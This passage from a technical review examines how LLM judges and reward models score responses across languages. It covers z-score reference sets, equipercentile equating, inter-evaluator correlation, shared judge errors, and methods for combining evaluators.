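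In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) tested directly whether language affects which response a judge prefers. Four judges compared 419 pairs of responses in English, in Chinese and in a mixture of the two. Switching from English to either other version changed 10.7 to 14.4% of the verdicts. Part of this is general instability, since swapping the positions of the two English responses changed 13.6% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 9.3% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's. But all four judges were also 2.7 to 6.0 points less accurate in Chinese than in English. Some of that loss may come from the translations, which GPT-4.1 Mini produced and Yin checked only automatically.

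Gureja and colleagues found inconsistent preferences on their translated benchmark too, and the more accurate evaluator was not always the more consistent. Outside English, Gemma 2 9B averaged 76.6% accuracy and Llama 3 70B averaged 71.8%, but Llama's choices agreed more closely with its choices in English. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for judges and more than 8% for reward models from English to the other languages. Newer evaluators do better on this benchmark, as *CroCo* (2026) reports for a Skywork reward model and a Qwen judge.

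How much a developer can trust the order depends on the language. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), a judge's choices agreed with those of native speakers about equally well in English, Korean and Chinese, with kappas between 0.63 and 0.66, though each language had only one annotator. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had seven judges choose between a right and a wrong answer in 15 languages. Accuracy was highest in European languages and lowest in Swahili and Yoruba, where some judges did little better than chance. The 23 languages of the Cambridge study include no African language other than Arabic, so its accuracy figures could not show this weakness.

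Comparisons may still be more reliable than grades in such languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) summarises a study of Indian languages in which the average kappa between the judge and humans was 0.49 for comparisons and 0.31 for direct grades. Agreement was very low in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi, even for comparisons.

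Putting two languages in the same pair brings the offset problem back. Zhou, Luo and colleagues found that most judges favoured the English answer when the question was in English. When Yin showed judges the same answer in English and Chinese, the judges called a tie in 82 to 98% of cases and otherwise picked the Chinese version more often.

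## How the choice of mean and standard deviation changes the result

A z-score depends on both the raw score and the reference set, meaning the scores used to calculate the mean and standard deviation. In the Cambridge study of 23 languages, the same raw scores from the smaller Skywork reward model put English 0.70, 0.80, 1.24 or 2.53 standard deviations below the average language, depending on the reference set.

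### Four reference sets for the same scores

A researcher could normalise each reward model's 9,200 scores together, or normalise the 2,300 scores in each split separately. They could also first average the scores of the 100 responses for each language and split. This leaves 92 averages per model, which can be normalised together or as four sets of 23, one for each split.

| Reference set | What subtracting the mean removes | What one unit means |
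|---|---|---|
| All 9,200 responses | The model's overall level | The typical distance of a response from the model's mean |
| 2,300 responses in each split | The model's level on that split | The typical distance of a response from the split's mean |
| All 92 averages | The model's overall level | The typical distance of a language's average on one split from the model's mean |
| 23 averages in each split | The model's level on that split | The typical distance of a language's average from the split's mean |

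Average scores vary less than the scores of single responses, because good and bad responses partly cancel out. The standard deviation of averages is therefore smaller, and dividing by it gives a larger z-score difference for the same gap between two languages.

All four reference sets include every language, so subtracting the mean preserves the differences between languages. Dividing by the standard deviation of the 23 language averages, however, removes the overall size of those differences, because the normalised averages always have a standard deviation of 1.

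### Which reference set the Cambridge study used

Zhou and colleagues write in their text that they normalised the reward models' scores within each model and split, but the caption of their table of z-scores describes normalising within each model only. Readers can tell from the numbers in the table which description is right, and also that the mean and standard deviation were calculated from the averages.

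The column for the smaller Skywork model has 92 entries, one for each combination of language and split. They add up to 0.04, so their mean is 0.00. Their squares add up to 91.09, and dividing by 91 (one less than the number of entries) gives a variance of 1.00, so the standard deviation is also 1.00. The other three models' columns also have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

If the researchers had normalised single responses and then averaged the results, the 92 entries would have had a standard deviation well below 1 (about 0.56 for this model). If they had normalised within each split, each split's entries would have averaged zero. Instead, the entries average 0.76 on Chat, −0.08 on Chat-Hard, 0.72 on Reasoning and −1.40 on Safety.

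The standard deviation used for the published scores mostly reflects differences between the splits rather than between languages. Differences between the splits account for about 77% of the variance among the 92 averages, mainly because the model gives much lower scores on Safety. Without Safety, the standard deviation would have been smaller, and every remaining gap between languages would have looked larger.

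*YNTP-100* (Ding and Ito, 2025), a benchmark of how well language models predict a particular person's next message, is similarly unclear about which mean and standard deviation it uses. It tested models on 100 people in three languages and z-normalised six measures of success. According to the table's caption, the mean and standard deviation come from each column of averages, but according to the appendix, they come from individual users. The table includes z-scores as low as −3.97 for averages over about 33 people, which fits the caption better. Each language also has its own columns, so readers cannot use the z-scores to tell whether the models did better in English or in Japanese.

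### Renormalising the published averages

Zhou and colleagues do not report what their z-scores would be if they had normalised the averages within each split, but anyone can calculate this from the table. The results for the smaller Skywork model are:

| Split | Mean of the 23 averages | Standard deviation | English, published | English, renormalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.76 | 0.44 | −0.21 | −2.20 |
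| Chat-Hard | −0.08 | 0.66 | −2.09 | −3.07 |
| Reasoning | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.05 | −2.18 |
| Safety | −1.40 | 0.50 | −2.72 | −2.67 |
| Average of the four | 0.00 | | −1.24 | −2.53 |

English's published score of 0.05 on Reasoning is the lowest of the 23 languages on that split, and it looks average only because it is compared with scores on the other splits. Its published score of −2.72 on Safety is low partly because the model scores every language low on Safety, and partly because it scores English even lower.

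English's average roughly doubles because the standard deviations within the splits are about half the published unit. The ranking changes only slightly. Hebrew drops from sixth to eighth, behind Polish and Vietnamese, and Italian overtakes Turkish, but the top five and bottom five languages keep their order. Hebrew led Polish by only 0.005 in the published scores, which is within rounding error, and trails it by 0.09 after renormalisation.

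The order can change because renormalising changes how much weight each split has. In the published scores, a gap of 0.3 counts the same on every split. After renormalisation, it counts more than twice as much on Reasoning, where languages differ little, as on Chat-Hard, where they differ most. The order based on the average published score therefore depends most on the splits with large differences between languages, while renormalisation makes every split affect the order equally.

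### Measuring the gap against single responses

To judge how large a language difference is, researchers need to compare it with something other than language differences, usually the spread of scores across single responses. The study does not publish this spread for the smaller Skywork model, but readers can calculate it from the study's other statistics.

The share of variance that language explains, R², is the variance of the language averages divided by the variance of all the responses. Dividing the standard deviation of the language averages by the square root of R² therefore gives the standard deviation of the responses. On Chat, R² is 0.078 and the language averages have a standard deviation of 0.43 (here dividing by 23 instead of 22), so

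$$d_{\text{responses}} = \frac{0.43}{\sqrt{0.078}} \approx 1.5$$

in published units. The other splits give values between 1.5 and 1.6. For all four splits together, R² follows from the F-statistic, with k = 23 languages and N = 9,200 scores:

$$R^2 = \frac{F(k-1)}{F(k-1) + N - k}$$

An F of 29.10 gives an R² of 0.065 and a standard deviation of 1.78. Combining the four within-split figures with the differences between splits also gives 1.78, so the two sets of published statistics agree. The model's scores for English and for Greek, its highest-scoring language, then come out as follows:

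| Reference set | English | Greek | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 averages in each split | −2.53 | 1.62 | 4.2 |
| 92 averages (published) | −1.24 | 0.76 | 2.0 |
| 2,300 responses in each split | −0.80 | 0.49 | 1.3 |
| 9,200 responses | −0.70 | 0.43 | 1.1 |

The same conversion roughly halves the study's headline figure, the gap between Greek and English averaged over the four reward models. The published gap is 1.08, and Zhou and colleagues call differences of this size substantial, at "±0.5 on a ±1 scale". With all 9,200 responses as each model's reference set, the gap is about 0.54 standard deviations. Greek is still first and English last, and the order in between hardly changes.

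A gap of half a standard deviation is still large enough to matter for a threshold, but a reader who mistakes the published unit for the standard deviation of the responses would think the gap is twice as large.

The published unit also differs between models. It equals 0.57 response standard deviations for BTRM, 0.56 for the smaller Skywork model, 0.48 for the larger one and 0.35 for URM. A score of 1 is therefore a smaller shift for URM than for BTRM, relative to how widely each model's scores vary.

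Response-level units have a weakness too, because they depend on which responses the researchers include. If the Cambridge study had included the preferred responses as well as the rejected ones, the scores would probably have been more spread out, and the same raw gap between Greek and English would have been a smaller fraction of a standard deviation. Two studies can therefore report different z-score gaps for the same evaluator even when the raw gap is the same in both.

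### Small share of variance, consistent effect

The share of variance that language explains also depends on the reference set. With the splits combined, it ranges from 0.6% for Aya Expanse to 6.5% for the smaller Skywork model. When each split is analysed separately, the Skywork model's share is higher on three of the four, reaching 16.5% on Chat-Hard, because the total no longer includes differences between splits. On Reasoning, where the languages differ least, it is 4.0%. Other sources of variation can explain much more than language does with the splits combined. In Sunkavalli's study of essay grading, the choice of judge accounted for 16.7% of the total variance.

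For Aya Expanse, the F-statistic implies that individual grades have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, while its 23 language averages span only 0.49 points.

An effect's share of variance can make it look less consistent than it is, because most of the remaining variance comes from differences in quality between responses. Suppose the smaller Skywork model scores a random Greek response and a random English one from the same split. If the scores follow a bell curve, the Greek response scores higher about 82% of the time. If the two are translations of the same response, quality no longer affects the comparison, and only the language-by-item interaction can make the English version score higher. For this model, the interaction makes up 14.8% of the variance left after subtracting the language means. If the interaction is about as large for these two languages as for the others, the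 Greek version should score higher well over 90% of the time.

Both percentages describe the same gap of 2.0 published units. The first is useful for comparing different responses across languages, and the second for judging whether a translation would have passed the same filter.

### Hidden weights in an average of evaluators

The study averages the judges' grades in points, so a judge whose averages differ more between languages has more influence on the order of the languages, even though all the judges use the same scale. On Chat, M-Prometheus's language averages run from 2.59 to 3.75, a range of 1.16 points, while Aya Expanse's run from 4.37 to 4.74, a range of 0.37.

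The judges' combined average on Chat is 0.53 points higher for Hindi than for Italian. M-Prometheus accounts for 55% of that gap and Aya Expanse for 5%.

M-Prometheus gives English its third-highest average on Chat, while the other three judges put English near the bottom. Because M-Prometheus's scores have the widest range, they raise English's combined average to 3.72, the same as Czech's. Z-normalising each judge's 23 Chat averages before combining them gives English −0.85 and Czech −0.47.

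Normalising with individual grades instead would leave M-Prometheus's larger influence nearly intact. The F-statistics imply that the standard deviation of its grades over all splits is about 1.5 points, almost the same as Aya Expanse's 1.4, so dividing by these numbers would scale both evaluators almost equally. M-Prometheus has more influence because its grades vary more from one language to another.

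Whether to remove that extra influence depends on the purpose. Dividing by the spread of each judge's language averages gives every judge equal influence on the order of the languages, even a judge whose averages barely differed and whose order was mostly chance. To estimate how much language shifts scores on average, it is better to keep the differences in spread between judges, because they are part of what the researcher wants to measure.

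The reward models also have unequal influence, even after z-normalisation. Averaging each model's published scores over the four splits gives 23 results, with a standard deviation of 0.45 for the smaller Skywork model and 0.21 for the larger one. Normalising gave the 92 averages the same overall spread for both models, but more of the larger model's spread comes from differences between splits.

### What a linear rescaling cannot align

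A maximum grade can hide part of a language difference before any rescaling. Aya Expanse gives Ukrainian Chat responses an average grade of 4.74. Grades are whole numbers with a maximum of 5, so at least 74% of the responses must have received a 5. If switching to another language makes this judge more lenient, most of its grades cannot go any higher.

| Split | Aya Expanse, mean grade | Highest minus lowest language |
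|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.54 | 0.37 |
| Chat-Hard | 4.40 | 0.58 |
| Reasoning | 4.01 | 1.10 |
| Safety | 3.07 | 0.86 |

The languages differ least on the split where the grades are closest to the maximum, which is the pattern a ceiling effect would produce. This evidence is only suggestive, because the splits also contain different tasks. Even with rejected responses, the ceiling seems to affect this judge's grades on Chat.

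Dividing by the standard deviation does not reliably correct for a ceiling, because a ceiling shrinks both the language gap and the spread of grades, but not necessarily in the same proportion. A ceiling also skews the distribution, with many grades at the top and a long tail below. A judge's best possible grade may then be half a standard deviation above its mean, while its worst grade is three standard deviations below. That judge cannot give any response a z-score of 2, although another judge with a symmetrical distribution may do so.

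Z-normalisation also doesn't correct for uneven grade steps. A judge may raise a score from 4 to 5 for a small improvement but require a large one to raise it from 2 to 3. The two steps remain equal after normalisation because both are divided by the same standard deviation.

Kim and colleagues' experiment with score ranges shows how much scores can still disagree after a linear conversion, in their case to a 0–100 scale. After conversion, 14.2% of the scores given on twelve other ranges differed by more than 10 points from those given on the 0–5 range, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. Differences of more than 10 points were more common in tasks that require judgement, such as assessing writing (19.9% of scores on average), than in tasks with a checkable answer (11.8%).

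This conversion uses the ends of the range given in the prompt, while z-normalisation uses the scores the judge gave. With a range from 6 to 7, 16.0% of the scores differed from the reference by more than 10 points. With a range from 6.2 to 7.2, 81.5% did, probably because the judge treated 7 as the top mark, which converts to only 80 out of 100 on that range. If that lowered all scores equally, subtracting their mean would remove the error.

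Other changes were less uniform. On IFEval, which tests whether responses follow explicit instructions, switching from a 0–5 range to a 0–10 range lowered the average by only 1.8 points, but 20.0% of the scores moved by more than 10 points. Some of this may be random variation between runs, but adding the same amount to every score could not undo changes that are so much larger for a fifth of the responses than for the rest.

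### Matching percentiles instead

Educational testing has a method for scales that differ in shape. Exam boards write several versions of a test, and some turn out harder than others. To make the scores interchangeable, they can use equipercentile equating, which matches each score on one version with the score that has the same percentile rank on the other. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, traces the method to Kelley in 1923 and writes it as

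$$e(x) = G^{-1}\big(F(x)\big)$$

where F(x) is the percentile rank of a score x on the first version, and G⁻¹ finds the score with that rank on the second. For evaluators, x would be one judge's grade and e(x) its equivalent on another judge's scale.

In an invented example, judge A gives the grades 1 to 5 to 5%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60% of the responses. Judge B gives them to 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of the same responses. A's 5s cover the percentile ranks from 40 to 100, so their midpoint is 70. The 70th percentile on B's scale is the boundary between 3 and 4, so matching by percentile converts A's 5 to 3.5. The linear conversion instead matches A's mean and standard deviation to B's.

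| Judge A's grade | Equivalent on B's scale, linear | Equivalent on B's scale, equipercentile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.14 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.79 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 2.76 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 3.72 | 3.50 |

The two methods nearly agree in the middle of the scale. At the bottom, the linear method converts A's 1 to a negative number, which makes no sense on B's scale. The equipercentile method gives 0.75 because it spreads each whole grade over half a point on either side. Neither method can determine which of the responses that A graded 5 would get a 5 from B, because A gave them all the same grade.

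Moses cites a long-standing recommendation to use the linear method when the two distributions have similar shapes, because it then gives nearly the same result as the equipercentile method. *Propensity Score Methods for Local Test Score Equating* (2024) notes that increasingly smoothing the distributions turns the equipercentile conversion into the linear one, so intermediate amounts of smoothing give options between the two.

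The equipercentile method needs more data because it estimates a whole distribution instead of just a mean and standard deviation. *The biggest equating study in the world ever* used simulations to compare methods of exam equating on samples of 50 to 2,000 candidates. Other methods worked best with up to 100 candidates per version, and the study recommended a smoothed equipercentile method, among others, only for samples of at least 500. The study covered the harder case in which different candidates take each version. Evaluators can all score the same responses, and this design, which Moses calls a single-group design, needs smaller samples.

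The 2,300 scores per split in the Cambridge study provide less information than 2,300 independent scores would, because they come from only 100 responses in 23 translations, and translations of the same response tend to get similar scores. Smoothing can reduce chance irregularities, but it can't make up for the small number of responses.

### When the conversion depends on the language

Matching two distributions does not by itself make scores interchangeable. Moses lists six requirements for equating. The tests must measure the same thing, under the same conditions, with equally high reliability. Converting from X to Y must be the reverse of converting from Y to X, which rules out ordinary regression. The choice of version must make no difference to a candidate, and the conversion must be the same whichever group of candidates supplies the data. Moses describes these requirements as ideals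 that real tests rarely meet in full.

Evaluators may not meet the first condition if they disagree about which responses are good or which languages to score higher. Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.06 between the average scores per language from Aya Expanse and the smaller Skywork model.

Researchers can test the last requirement, population invariance, directly. Dorans and Holland (2000) proposed measures of how much a conversion differs between groups of candidates in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*. For evaluators, the groups can be languages. On Chat, M-Prometheus's grades are lower than Aya Expanse's by an average of 1.24 points in English, 0.89 in Hindi and 1.94 in Italian. A conversion from Aya Expanse's grades to M-Prometheus's that is right on average for English would be about 0.7 points too high for Italian.

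Fitting a separate conversion for each language would solve this only by making M-Prometheus's language averages the standard. Aya Expanse's converted grades would show the same average gap between Hindi and Italian as M-Prometheus's, whatever the gap in Aya Expanse's original grades, so each judge's results would appear to confirm the other's.

Matching every language to a common distribution goes further and removes the gaps altogether, as standardising within each language does. A teaching module on equating from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME, 2025) describes the corresponding choice for exams. If the average rises from 27 to 30 between two years with different test versions, we cannot tell from the raw scores whether the test became easier or the candidates improved. One alternative to equating is to convert the scores so that they have the same distribution each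 year, but this would remove any real improvement in the average.

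## What an average means when evaluators rank the languages differently

Z-normalisation puts evaluators' scores on a common scale but keeps each evaluator's ranking of the languages. If one reward model scores English highest and another scores it lowest, the average of their normalised scores puts English in the middle.

### Why rescaling cannot change agreement

Let x and y be two evaluators' average scores in each language, with standard deviations $d_x$ and $d_y$. Their Pearson correlation is

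$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)}{d_x\,d_y}$$

Z-normalisation replaces x by ax + b and y by cy + e, where a and c are positive. The constants b and e have no effect, because covariances and standard deviations depend only on distances from the mean. The factors a and c cancel:

$$r' = \frac{ac\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)}{(a\,d_x)(c\,d_y)} = r$$

The Spearman correlation also stays the same, because each evaluator's languages keep their order.

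Researchers can check whether low agreement is only a matter of scale by comparing Krippendorff's alpha, which falls when judges score at different levels, with the Spearman correlation, which does not. Judges who differ only in scale will have a low alpha and a high Spearman correlation. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, reports both figures for three judges who scored the same 200 samples. The two were nearly identical, so rescaling would not have fixed the low agreement.

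The proof does not apply when a researcher rescales each split separately and then combines the splits. The correlation of the combined scores can then change, because rescaling changes the splits' weights. In the Cambridge study of 23 languages, the two Skywork reward models' averages over all four splits have a correlation of 0.25. Z-normalising each split's 23 averages before combining them lowers it to 0.11. The normalisation gives more weight to Reasoning, where the two models' correlation is −0.51.

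### How much the eight evaluators agree

On a workshop poster, Zhou and colleagues published the correlation between every pair of evaluators, based on their average scores per language over all splits:

| | Qwen | M-Prometheus | Llama | URM | BTRM | Skywork 27B | Skywork 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Qwen | | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
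| M-Prometheus | | | −0.04 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Llama | | | | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| URM | | | | | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| BTRM | | | | | | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| Skywork 27B | | | | | | | 0.25 |

The 28 correlations average 0.31. The average is 0.35 between judges, 0.41 between reward models, and 0.25 between a judge and a reward model. With only 23 languages, a correlation has to exceed about 0.41 to differ significantly from zero on a standard test, and eight of the 28 do.

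The poster nevertheless announces "Strong Agreement" and calls the correlations remarkably high, citing the mean of 0.53 for Chat-Hard, the highest of the four splits. Zhou and colleagues are more cautious in the July 2026 version of the paper. They describe the correlations as moderate within model families and weaker across them, with some close to zero, and claim agreement mainly about which languages rank highest and lowest.

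Model families explain less of the pattern than this suggests. The highest correlation, 0.77, is between BTRM, which is based on Qwen, and the smaller Skywork model, which is based on Llama. The two Skywork models have the same training data, yet their correlation is only 0.25. Chance differences between items lower correlations, but based on the study's variance statistics, they appear to make up only about 6% or less of the variance in either Skywork model's language averages.

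The claim about the extremes is that Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic are in the top quarter for nearly every evaluator, and that Italian, French, Spanish and English cluster in the bottom quarter. The published averages allow a count, taking a quarter to be six languages:

| Language | Evaluators with it in their top six | Evaluators with it in their bottom six |
|---|---|---|
| Greek | 7 | 0 |
| Hindi | 6 | 0 |
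| Persian | 6 | 0 |
| Arabic | 4 | 1 |
| Hebrew | 3 | 1 |
| English | 1 | 6 |

The claim is fair for Hindi and English but not for Hebrew or Arabic. Evaluators are most consistent in ranking Greek, which the claim leaves out. The main exception is M-Prometheus, which ranks English fourth and Arabic near the bottom.

### English first and last

The clearest reversal is on Reasoning, where the larger Skywork model gives English the highest average of the 23 languages and the smaller one gives it the lowest. The table shows the Reasoning averages for three languages, z-normalised across all 23 languages for each model.

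| Language | Skywork 27B | Skywork 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.95 | −2.18 | −0.12 |
| Hindi | −0.57 | 0.10 | −0.23 |
| Indonesian | −1.35 | −1.30 | −1.32 |

English and Hindi have similar averages, but each model scores Hindi fairly close to its own mean, while the two models score English about two standard deviations from their means in opposite directions. A single threshold for all languages would therefore tend to favour English maths and code answers under the larger model and penalise them under the smaller one. A developer who reads only the average would miss this and expect either model to treat English like most other languages.

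Adding the other two reward models does not solve the problem. Both give English their second-lowest Reasoning average, and English is also second-lowest in the study's average of all four models. One of the four ranks English first, so a reader could mistake the combined result for a consensus.

### The spread and reliability of an average

Disagreement also shrinks the differences in an average. Suppose k evaluators each have language scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let r be the mean correlation between pairs. The variance of their average is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

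$$\frac{k + k(k-1)r}{k^2} = \frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

The standard deviation is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}}$$

It is 1 if the evaluators agree perfectly and $1/\sqrt{k}$ if their scores are unrelated. For the eight Cambridge evaluators, it would be 0.63 over all splits and 0.77 on Chat-Hard. An average of z-scores is therefore not itself a z-score. A language at −0.63 in the combined average is as far from the middle, relative to the other languages, as one at −1 for a single evaluator. Language gaps on Chat-Hard would also look about a fifth larger than gaps over all splits, simply because the evaluators agree more there. (These figures assume that each evaluator's language averages have a standard deviation of 1, unlike the study's published averages.)

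The Spearman–Brown formula uses the same two numbers to estimate how reliable the average is:

$$R = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

R is the expected correlation between this average and the average of k other evaluators of the same kind. For the eight evaluators, R is 0.78 over all splits and 0.90 on Chat-Hard. An average can be fairly reliable even when its evaluators agree only weakly, because their individual differences partly cancel out. At a mean correlation of 0.31, raising R to 0.90 over all splits would take about 20 evaluators.

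*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) measures the reliability of an average with a different statistic, an intraclass correlation for absolute agreement. This correlation counts differences in evaluators' severity as disagreement, so z-normalisation can raise it without changing R.

### When evaluators share their mistakes

A high R means that a similar panel would give a similar result, but the result could still be wrong. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each judge's error into a part c that all the judges share and a part u that is specific to the judge. If these parts are independent and every u has the same variance, the error of an average of k judges has variance

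$$\mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{k}$$

Adding judges reduces the second term but not the first. The disagreement between judges depends only on u, so judges can agree almost completely and still share a large error.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that the shared error cannot be identified from the evaluators' scores alone. Adding any pattern h across the responses to their true quality, and subtracting it from every evaluator's error, leaves the scores unchanged. For example, eight evaluators that wrongly add 0.3 to the score of every Hindi response would produce the same data as eight accurate evaluators scoring Hindi responses that really were 0.3 better. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as human ratings or checks of the translations.

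Where researchers know the right answers, they can measure how often judges make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. Each judge was right on 91 to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The researchers convert such correlations into an effective number of independent judges:

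$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

This is 1 divided by the variance of the average derived above, where r is now the correlation between the judges' errors. The three judges are equivalent to 1.4 judges with independent errors.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an effective number of 2.2 for nine judges from seven model families that classified how one sentence relates to another. When all nine agreed, their verdict matched the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time, but independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong at once.

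Judges from different companies can still make the same errors, plausibly because their training data and methods are similar. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers and 0.40 between three Gemini models. Between a frontier judge and a small open-weight judge, it was only 0.07. Combining both kinds raised the effective number of judges, but the majority vote was more accurate with the three frontier judges alone (93.3%) than with the mixed panel (91.5%).

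These figures show why a correlation of 0.31 is hard to interpret. The Spearman–Brown formula treats everything the evaluators have in common as signal, including any mistakes they share. However, the figures describe errors in choosing the better response, so they do not measure how much of the Cambridge evaluators' agreement about languages is shared error.

Researchers can sometimes check whether an average is accurate by using an outside standard. Margalit and colleagues compared their twelve models' grades for each other with known answers to TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The averaged peer grades correlated with accuracy at 0.904, while the models' grades for their own answers correlated at 0.538.

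### Standardising rewards before adding them

Developers who train a model with several rewards face a similar choice about when to normalise. *GDPO* (2026) recommends normalising each reward separately before adding them, whereas GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, adds them first and normalises the total.

Normalising rewards before adding them can give a different result from normalising their total, even when the rewards have the same scale. Suppose a model writes two answers to a prompt, and two tests each give a reward of 0 or 1. If one answer passes both tests and the other passes neither, the totals are 2 and 0. If the better answer passes only one test and the other still passes neither, the totals are 1 and 0. Normalising the totals gives 1 and −1 in both cases. Normalising each reward first and then adding gives 2 and −2 in the first case and 1 and −1 in the second, so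 training can still distinguish a complete success from a partial one.

Adding rewards before normalising them can also let one dominate when their scales differ. In *Two is better than one* (2026), one reward ranged from 0 to 1 and the other's scale depended on the size of the model's vocabulary. When the researchers added the rewards before normalising, the second one's influence on training was about ten times as large, and the trained model was less accurate.

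Z-normalisation still requires choosing a reference set. Scores change as the model learns, so *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) calculates each reward's mean and standard deviation once, from the starting model's answers, and keeps them fixed. *Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation* (2026) warns that statistics calculated in advance may not suit new data. It also notes that rescaling scores to a range from 0 to 1 instead is sensitive to outliers, and that using ranks discards the size of differences.

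Averaging judges' scores can work worse than combining them in other ways. *EvoLM* (2026) combined five small judges in several ways to train an evaluator. Averaging their scores gave 37.9% accuracy on RewardBench 2, compared with 46.2% for a rule based on score margins. The paper attributes the gap to differences in how the judges use the scale, but it did not test an average of z-scores, which would have shown how much of the gap came from scale alone.

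### Separate results and combined ranks

The simplest remedy is to report each evaluator's result next to the average. The English reversal is visible only because Zhou and colleagues published separate scores for every model. Separate results need no extra calculation, but eight evaluators and four splits give 32 columns, and a developer who has to make one decision must still combine them.

A common way to combine evaluators without z-scores is the Borda count. If an evaluator ranks n languages, the language at rank p gets n − p points, and each language's points are averaged over the evaluators. *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (2025), which used the method to compare language models, notes that the points need no normalisation. But every step between neighbouring ranks counts the same. On Chat-Hard, the smaller Skywork model's published averages for English, Chinese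 and Indonesian are −2.09, −0.90 and −0.67. The gap between English and Chinese is about five times the gap between Chinese and Indonesian, but each counts as one point.

Average Borda points don't show the Reasoning reversal either. English gets 22 points from the larger Skywork model and 0 from the smaller one, for an average of 11, the middle of the scale. The Copeland method, which *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) also describes, counts each candidate's wins and losses against every other candidate. With these two models, English would tie with all 22 other languages.

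### Models of evaluators

Rater models estimate how lenient each evaluator is together with the quality of what it scores. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that combines several kinds of reasoning, fits such a model to the scores that five evaluators gave the same responses. Their estimated leniency ranged from 0.54 logits (log-odds units) below average to 0.56 above.

If every evaluator scores every item, a simple additive model gives the same language differences as plain averages. The model is mainly useful when the data are incomplete, as in the translation scores that Knowles studied. It can then separate an annotator's severity from the quality of the sentences, provided that enough annotators score some of the same material.

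An additive model does not explain reversals. *CyclicJudge* (2026), for example, gives each judge one constant offset and leaves all interactions in the residual, the part the model does not explain. In such a model, the two Skywork models' opposite results for English would look like noise around −0.12. *Rating the Raters* (2026) advises researchers to treat poor fit as information about the raters, the items or the concept they are measuring, instead of adjusting the model until it fits.

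A mixed-effects model can represent this disagreement directly. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) uses such a model, in which judges differ in severity and in how much weight they give to a paper's characteristics. An equivalent model for languages would give each evaluator its own language offsets and estimate how much those offsets vary between evaluators.

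Over all four splits, the four reward models' published averages for English are −0.30, −0.46, −0.15 and −1.24, with a mean of −0.54. If these models were a random sample of reward models, the 95% confidence interval for the mean of all such models would run from −1.31 to 0.24. For Greek, it would run from 0.01 to 1.07. All four models score English below their average language, but four models are too few to show that reward models in general do so. These intervals also understate the uncertainty, because they don't account for English and Greek being the lowest and highest of 23 languages.

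### Weighting evaluators by accuracy

If some evaluators are better than others, a plain average gives the weak ones too much influence. *Who can we trust?* (2026) gives each judge a reliability parameter, which it estimates along with the ranking. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to choose different weights for each example. Over 16 combinations of judges and data, its average Spearman correlation was 0.039 higher than that of the strongest single judge, and it outperformed that judge in 12 of them. The best way to combine judges still depended on the task and the panel.

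Weighting the judges cannot remove an error they all share. Kohli found that weighting judges by accuracy, or using a related method, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would achieve, even when the correct answers were used to set the weights.

The human labels also have to measure the right thing. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) uses simulated preferences instead of human labels, but the language model that simulates them may make the same errors as the judges. Real human choices between two responses in the same language can't show which evaluator's language averages to trust, because language offsets cancel within a pair. To find that out, people who read several languages would have to rate responses in those languages on a common scale.

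### Penalising disagreement

A developer choosing between responses may prefer one that every evaluator rates fairly well to one that some rate very highly and others very poorly. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, build this preference into the choice. For ratings R₁ to Rₙ of one response, they calculate

$$V = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\beta R_i}\right)$$

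The exponential gives low ratings extra weight, and a larger β makes the rule more cautious. For small β, V is approximately the mean minus β/2 times the variance. With several reward models, DARC rescales each model's scores within a prompt, calculates V for each, and combines the results with the same kind of formula.

Zou and colleagues tested a version that finds the responses with nearly the best V, then picks the one with the least disagreement. People rated its choices 8.08 on average, compared with 7.56 for responses chosen by mean score alone. The improvement was 0.13 points on the fifth of prompts where raters disagreed least and 1.04 points on the fifth where they disagreed most. Because human ratings are expensive, the method can also estimate disagreement by rewording a response and measuring how much the reward changes. This estimate had a Spearman correlation of 0.65 with human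 disagreement, and the researchers recommend it for screening, not as an exact measure.

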